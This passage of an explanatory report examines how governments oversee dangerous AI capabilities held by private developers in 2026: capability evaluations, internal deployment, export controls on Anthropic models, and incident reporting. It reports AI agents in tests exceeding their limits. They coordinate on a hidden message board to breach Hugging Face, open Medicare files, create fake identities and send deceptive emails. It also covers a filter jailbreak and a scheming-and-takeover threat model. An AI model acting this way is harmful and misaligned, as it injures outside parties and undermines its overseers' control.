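# State oversight of dangerous AI capabilities in private hands

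## What does it mean for a developer to be outside state control?

A developer is outside state control when no government can find out what dangerous abilities its AI systems have, or when a government that does find out can do nothing about them. State oversight of AI means that a government learns what AI companies build, judges how dangerous it is and, where necessary, makes the companies change it. States built the first nuclear weapons themselves, so they knew about them from the start, but a handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI systems and are also the first to use them. During 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model could break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance, and Anthropic reported that its own could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

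### Terms

The systems at issue are large language models, programs that a company trains on text, computer code and other data until they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks alone. Training sets the values of a vast set of numbers inside the program, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, while some other developers publish theirs as open-weight models that anyone can download. Compute means the chips and running time used to train or run a model, and engineers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work. Frontier developers usually do this before releasing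 a new model, and they may never release it.

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could cause mass harm if misused or uncontrolled, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or helping with biological weapons. California's SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for mass harm at 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

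Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser is useful to both attackers and the browser's maker. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, credits Anthropic's latest model with roughly twice as many discoveries as the previous version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers this model under two names. Claude Fable has strong filters on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser filters and is available to organisations that apply and pass vetting. Because both products use the same model, there is no separate weapon for a state to ban, and the company decides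 how strict each product's filters are.

### What the models can do

Much of the evidence comes from the developers, who grade their own models against thresholds they wrote. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack if it can find zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not know about) in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

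OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases that conclusion partly on demonstrations. Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer once its browser had opened an HTML file, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an unprivileged account to full control. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of that material in training, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, also supports the conclusion but leaves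 room for doubt about how far the ability extends. Success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the elite tier.

OpenAI decided on the Critical rating itself and also chose its own response. It had paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, when it considered its new safeguards sufficient. On 3 September it released the model broadly (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

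Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before launch, so the government does not have to rely on what companies say about them. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. A later version of the model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

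AISI then spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate administrative domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

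The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded to alarms, one important Windows protection did not run, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on network defence, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Both cautions seem right, since the test is better evidence about the many networks that nobody monitors than about a bank with analysts on duty overnight.

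For biology and chemistry, the public evidence depends more on the developer. Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, and CB-2 means that it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. In one exercise for that model, 13 of 16 participants thought that a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) would have been impossible to finish within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but complained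 that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, and it applies to any threshold that the same organisation writes, measures and interprets.

### Why companies hold these capabilities, and why governments need the companies

Training a frontier model takes chips, people who know how to use them and a great deal of money. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that universities led the field a decade ago. She writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is now privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which pays more than universities can match. Both figures are second-hand, and the computing figure covers all AI work, not only the machines that could train a frontier model.

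The gap in money between developers and the state is easier to see. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic alone has computing commitments of $895 billion. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In the spring Anthropic pledged ten times CAISSI's annual budget to a single project, Glasswing, which lets selected companies use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISSI examines, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

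This imbalance makes the state a customer as well as a supervisor. When a model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids and hospitals, the government wants it for defence, and only the developer can supply it. The first recipients of Mythos in April included government agencies. On 9 June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 would go to cyberdefenders "in collaboration with the US government" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Within the month, the government had restricted access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on safety grounds. A government can consistently want a tool for its own defenders and out of everyone else's reach, but the two aims conflict in practice, because a government that punishes its supplier may lose the supply. In April, Just Security had already described Washington as dependent on a company with which it was openly at odds.

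The state also depends on developers for testing. AISI's examiners ran the OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards, which requires the developer's help when a model's weights are secret. CAISI tests models under what Hatheway describes as voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If a company withdrew from its agreement, the state would lose the source of much of what it knows.

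### Four conditions

Effective oversight is a state's ability to see what a developer holds, judge the risk, lawfully order a change and enforce the order. A developer can escape oversight if the state fails at any of these steps.

A developer escapes the state's notice when it runs a stronger model internally than any it has told the state about. Internal models can be quite different from those on sale. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and thezvi points out that the estimate concerned an internal model, not Mythos 5.2. Anthropic publishes risk assessments that cover unreleased models and internal use, but the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) has redactions.

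A state cannot judge a developer's test results if its examiners lack the staff or tools to check them. CAISI has no permanent leader, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Funding helps but is not enough. The better-funded AISI misjudged its own hardest range. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them took action against real people. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

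A developer is beyond the state's orders when it refuses an official request and no law lets the state compel it to comply. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require disclosure but give regulators no power to halt a release. Three bills before Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but all three were still proposals in early December. The June order restricting Fable 5 shows that the federal government can find some legal basis to act without them.

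Enforcement fails when the state's order comes too late or there is nothing for it to act on. For instance, the developer may have already published the model's weights, which nobody can then recall.

### Three situations that people confuse

People often use "beyond state control" to describe AI companies in situations that have little in common, and a remedy for one situation may do nothing for another.

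In the first case, a company operates lawfully but the state does not see its work. The company hides nothing, but officials lack the authority or the interest to inspect it. This is most likely with internal deployment, because a model that never reaches customers may never trigger a rule about releases. Better information would solve most of this problem. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use.

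Information helps much less when the state sees the danger but cannot or will not restrain the company. The government could learn of Astra's Critical rating without spying, because OpenAI announced it two days before the release. If the state lacks the legal power to act, a legislature can supply it, but unwillingness to act is a political problem. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Trump as strongly opposed to any binding AI regulation and doubts that Congress could find the 67 senators and 290 representatives it would need to override his veto. The unwillingness is not total, though. Hashim and colleagues say that a licensing bill now before the Senate would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

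A developer may also be outside a state's control because it hides or because it is in another jurisdiction. A hidden project has to be detected first, but a foreign one may already be visible. In July, British and American testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could assess the Chinese developer's model, at least provisionally, but neither government can give that developer orders in China. The Chinese government may still supervise it closely. The phrase "outside state control" doesn't specify which state, and a company can obey one government while being out of reach of every other.

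Nearly everything the public knows about dangerous capabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies' own publications or from outside testers they let in. The public would have neither source for a developer that published nothing and admitted no testers, so the 2026 findings don't show that only the companies that disclose such capabilities have them.

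## How much do governments see of what developers build and use internally?

Governments see the most of a frontier model in the weeks around its release. Before then, only the developer's staff and software use the model, and nearly everything officials know about it comes from the developer, often in a summary that arrives months later. Developers also use AI for some of their most consequential work during this period, including building the next model.

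### From training to release

During training, a government may not know that a model exists. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to announce a training run. New York comes closer, because a large developer must file a statement with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops or operates a frontier model there, and must renew it every two years. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the resulting register identifies the companies but not their models or what those models can do. California keeps no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers.

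Internal deployment begins when a company gives an unreleased model real work. It may have no exact start date, because engineers try the model on a few tasks, connect it to the company's code, and gradually come to depend on it. The internal version can also be more dangerous than the one customers eventually get. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and they may let a model run code on company servers or start training runs.

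Once a product is on sale, a regulator can learn about it without the company's help, because users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company produces none of this evidence. California would normally first learn of such a model from a confidential summary of the company's own risk assessment. These summaries are due every quarter, so a model put into use just after one is filed could run for about three months before the next.

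The US government may get to examine a model itself shortly before release. OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before the launch on 26 June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. At the officials' request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. News that officials had approved a broad launch came on 8 July. Officials therefore learned about GPT-5.6 in time to affect its release, but perhaps too late to affect how OpenAI had been using it.

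Both state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders, but neither requires one for a model that stays inside the company.

### The case for worrying about internal use

The main argument comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems can deceive the people who test them. The paper observes that skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource. A company whose model can do some of their work therefore has a strong incentive to use it internally first, where neither competitors nor regulators can watch. The model then helps to build a better model, which replaces it in the research, and the cycle repeats. Since all of this can happen before any release, the company's best system could end up far ahead of anything that outsiders have tested.

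Apollo Research sees two dangers in this. The company might lose control of its models, especially if one that secretly pursues its own goals helps train its successors. Or people at the company might misuse the models. A company that had pulled far ahead could gain economic and political power to rival a state's, and a small group inside it might even use the models to stage a coup.

Part of the premise has since come true. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. The system handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and people still direct it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the system's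 successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention.

A good reply to Apollo Research is that hiding a model is expensive. A developer with computing commitments in the hundreds of billions of dollars needs customers, and if it kept its best model to itself, it would lose sales to rivals with models nearly as good. Those rivals also use AI to speed up their research, so no single company's lead will necessarily grow. Experiments still take chips and time, however quickly a model can generate ideas for them. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up in research at Anthropic, which is a large gain in productivity but not a runaway process.

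This reply answers the worry about a sudden takeover better than the narrower worry about oversight. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its research runs at 1.9 times the old pace. By the release date it has done 5.7 months' worth of research at the old pace, so a regulator who sees only released models is almost twice as far behind as before. This estimate is crude, because faster research does not translate one for one into more capable models, but the gap can widen even if there is no explosion and nobody hides anything. Competition doesn't help the regulator, who falls further behind every company if they all speed up together. It is unclear whether the factor will keep rising as each model helps to build the next. A state can allow for the lag if the factor levels off, but if it keeps rising, a fixed reporting interval will cover more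 and more progress.

### What the law requires for models that stay inside

California and New York have nearly identical rules on internal use. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which leaves out internal models, but both add duties that cover internal use by large frontier developers. A developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. It must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, send the state quarterly summaries of them, and note in any incident report whether internal use was involved.

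The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. The comparison below follows Kwon and Casper, who analysed the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal-only models | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, for models with some development, deployment or operation in New York | Probably, when a company puts a model to work in a system "for own use" |
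| When the developer must assess risk | Before "extensive" internal use, as well as before release | Same as SB 53 | Throughout the model's life |
| What the regulator receives | Confidential quarterly summaries | Confidential quarterly summaries | A high-level description of safety processes; detailed reports on models placed on the market |
| Who decides that a change to a model matters | The developer, by criteria in its own framework | The developer, by criteria in its own framework | The developer, which judges whether a change is "material" |
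| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Serious incidents at any stage, even if the company never releases the model |

The "probably" in the European column rests on several steps of legal reasoning. The AI Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's own use. But the provision on general-purpose models covers only placing on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, partly closes that gap. If a provider builds its model into a system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Internal use nearly always involves such a system, since a model needs tools, permissions and connections to be useful. Kwon and Casper conclude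 that the Act covers most models used inside companies. In their reading, its exemption for scientific research does not extend to speeding up the development of commercial models.

Kwon and Casper also find that the Code requires detailed model reports only when a company places a model on the market, so European regulators mainly get the high-level description of internal models. But if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, as they read it, the detailed report should be due too. Until someone with authority settles this, a developer can argue for sending less. Their reading also concerns use inside the EU, so it may not cover a model that runs only in a company's American offices.

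### Where internal models slip through

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these rules into three gaps, one of which is unclear scope. Neither American law defines "extensive" internal use, so the test could be hours of use, the number of staff using the model, or how far the company relies on the results. A developer could keep describing a model as research long after its engineers had come to depend on it.

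Another gap comes from rules written for finished products. Companies keep the products they sell fairly stable because customers need stability, but they can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then adjusts it throughout February with new training on the company's data, new tools and new working arrangements. By March the system may be much more capable. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have had to disclose any of them. The Code of Practice handles this better than the American laws because it ties a new assessment to changes in computing power or in the tools a model can use. The developer still decides whether those changes have undermined its earlier safety case.

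The remaining gap is a lack of information, and it is the hardest to close. Legislators could fix the other two gaps with better drafting, but even with a perfect definition of "extensive," regulators would still depend on the developer to report that it had met the definition. A regulator usually establishes that a company falls under a law and then demands documents. With internal models, the facts that would bring the company under the law are in those documents. A federal bill from 2025 has the same problem. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The states also cannot easily check what they do receive, because the laws call for summaries, not test data, and neither law sets up an independent way to verify them.

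The vagueness is partly due to the overlap between using a model and doing research on it. A model that writes code for its own successor is doing the company's work and is also part of an experiment. Legislators need a definition narrow enough not to burden ordinary research but broad enough that companies can't avoid it.

California's reliance on the companies is also deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the claims. The evidence is supposed to inform stricter or better rules later. This approach suits a field in which a rule could easily become obsolete within a year.

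More than a year after the law passed, though, California had made more progress on trust than on verification. According to Ziosi, the state still had to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It would also need stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents and a plan for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Incident reports can contain little detail. Under the statute's text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can file one too, but they are unlikely to witness an incident inside a company.

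### The voluntary channel in Washington

No federal law requires developers to show the government their models, so it relies on CAISI's testing agreements with them. OpenAI and Anthropic entered theirs in 2024 (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI entered theirs on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

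President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

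The order does little to help the government see how developers use models internally. The early-access period counts back from a planned release, so it never begins for a model that the company plans to keep in-house. The period can last at most thirty days, and a developer could offer only five. The classified test measures cyber ability, so a model with worrying biology capabilities but ordinary hacking skills might not qualify.

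Officials had an AI framework ready by early August but kept it from the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Public knowledge of its contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and leaves out open-weight models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The threshold in the NSA's test is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company might therefore not know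 whether it has built a model the government wants to see.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported two further terms relevant to internal use. Officials reportedly asked for models as close as possible to their launch-ready form, not for early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development). This makes sense for judging a product, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, but it also means that the government examines the model after the company has finished most of its own work with it. The other term would limit the company's own employees' access to the model while the government reviews it. If officials apply it strictly, this would be a rare case of the state restricting internal deployment, though only for a few weeks at the end of development.

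The Center for American Progress, a progressive policy group, argues that the channel is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to withdraw two Anthropic models from public use, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the Center's view, companies cooperate because they have seen what can happen to one that displeases the administration. The sequence of events supports the argument, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway. If the argument is right, the government probably sees more before a release than the text of the order suggests. But this kind of pressure depends on a planned release, so a company can avoid it by not releasing its models.

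### Who does the looking

Early access is only useful if someone competent examines the model. CAISSI, the main civilian body that does this, has a fraction of AISI's budget and has had unstable leadership over the past year. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes how the centre's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April and how his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. In the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Some critics fear this will politicise the findings, while other observers hope it will bring attention and money.

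In June, administration officials also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had it take down the announcement of its May agreements as well. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still appeared in July.

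An agency can be well informed without publishing what it knows. CAISSI kept testing models for the government after June, and there are good reasons not to publish instructions for breaking into computer systems. But AISI has published results for named American models, including the conditions that made its tests easier than a real attack, and outsiders have been able to dispute them. Nobody outside the US government can dispute CAISSI's unpublished work, or tell whether its small staff is catching what the companies miss. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September has the same weakness. President Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will monitor the result.

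### How late the news arrives

Two incidents in 2026 give an idea of the delays. Both involved OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it.

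The warning signs dated back to early May, according to an account, relayed by Nolan, of a talk by two OpenAI researchers. Agents in a test of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents swapped partial attacks and divided up the work. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The evidence built up on OpenAI's own systems for more than two months before the company made the connection.

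No reporting deadline would have made much difference, because OpenAI did not connect the incident with itself until 20 July. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had applied from the first day of the attack, the report would have been due by 14 July. Faster reporting rules shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and the government learning of it, but not the time before the discovery, which was longer in this case.

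In the other incident, the delay was longer and its cause is less certain. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of this from others on 10 September, 84 days later. It is unclear from these dates how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed and how much came while it investigated or decided whom to tell. The difference matters because better monitoring would shorten the first part, while a legal duty to notify would shorten the second.

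The Medicare case also shows a gap in the American rules. Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state may pass them on to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Kwon and Casper's account of the law doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients. A developer could meet its deadline in California without telling the country whose files its agent had opened.

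Like OpenAI, Anthropic found out late. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta reported a similar breach a week later.

A government that runs its own tests does not have to wait for a company to tell it what happened. In July, AISI's examiners gave models internet access with key cyber safeguards off, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to real people. AISI made the episode public by early August. But even with direct access, AISI did not stop the models in time,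 and it has since been building real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

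## Can a government stop a developer that refuses?

In June 2026 the US government used a single letter to take Anthropic's two strongest models off the market worldwide. Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request to fix or withdraw one of them, but it obeyed the letter within hours. The letter limited who could use the models but not what Anthropic could build. In a separate dispute, the government has punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, but the company has not given in.

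### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with looser filters, to a smaller group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers worked with the company in the weeks before the launch and together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's filters.

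Within three days, officials had heard about a jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, says that Amazon reportedly gave the administration a report on it and that the White House worried about China gaining access. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request.

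The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Fortune (2026) was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

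On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls. Its short notice, which Willison (2026) reproduced, did not explain what had changed or on what terms the controls were lifted. Customers began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic distinguishes between a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of a model's cyber abilities, and a narrow one, which gets limited help in particular circumstances. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

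Sacks described something much worse, saying that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The government presented the export order as a last resort.

The two sides disagree about facts that an independent tester could check by giving the same tasks to Fable and GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 did equally well, withdrawing Fable protected nobody, because an attacker could switch models. If Fable did much better, the government had good reason to act fast. Anthropic's own review doesn't settle the question. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company examined the report it believed had prompted the order, but officials may have had other evidence.

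Anthropic also objected that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against recalling a model over any flaw at all. It is weaker for a company's most capable model, because a gap in the filters matters more when the model behind them is stronger. A bypass of Fable's filters gives a member of the public some of what Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted Mythos customers. This may be why RANE describes the jailbreak as a route to Mythos 5 while Anthropic and Sacks talk about Fable.

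### How an export rule reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government the power to decide which goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A technology usually needs a licence because it is on the department's control list. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on that list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so officials needed another way to restrict their export.

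The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an "is informed" letter, with which it tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and the requirement applies immediately. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the law that Commerce cited in it. One provision was a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The essay argues that this was an odd choice because the order covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology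 essential to national security. That section fits a new AI model better, but it allows controls only on exports.

The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, that counts as an export to the person's home country. When an engineer from India on a temporary visa opens controlled source code in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to India. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

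A company that carries out such a transaction without a licence breaks the law. Wilful violations of the 2018 Act carry up to 20 years in prison, so executives have a strong reason to comply before they challenge the licence requirement.

### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal basis for the order "facially plausible", even though he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He considers the weights the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, so a control on the weights would not affect them.

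Rozenshtein therefore considers whether the answers themselves could be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer that helped someone build such software might count as technology. Even then, the government would have to explain why it banned all foreign access and not only the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks it would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from safe ones, which leads back to the dispute over the jailbreak.

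The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a hosted model is not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. As for the theory about answers, the essay points out that Commerce applied the licence requirement to the two models by name and did not specify any dangerous outputs.

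Commerce could reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because rival developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that programmers can sometimes work backwards from ordinary finished software to its source code, but the regulations don't treat the finished program as a deemed export.

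The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use is an export, and he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. He wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and the essay has the stronger case now that the letter's text is known.

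On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds legal software, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, so the court no longer had a ban to overturn. Courts are usually reluctant to rule on orders that no longer apply, so this case may never settle whether Commerce could lawfully send a similar letter again.

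### When the state wants fewer restrictions

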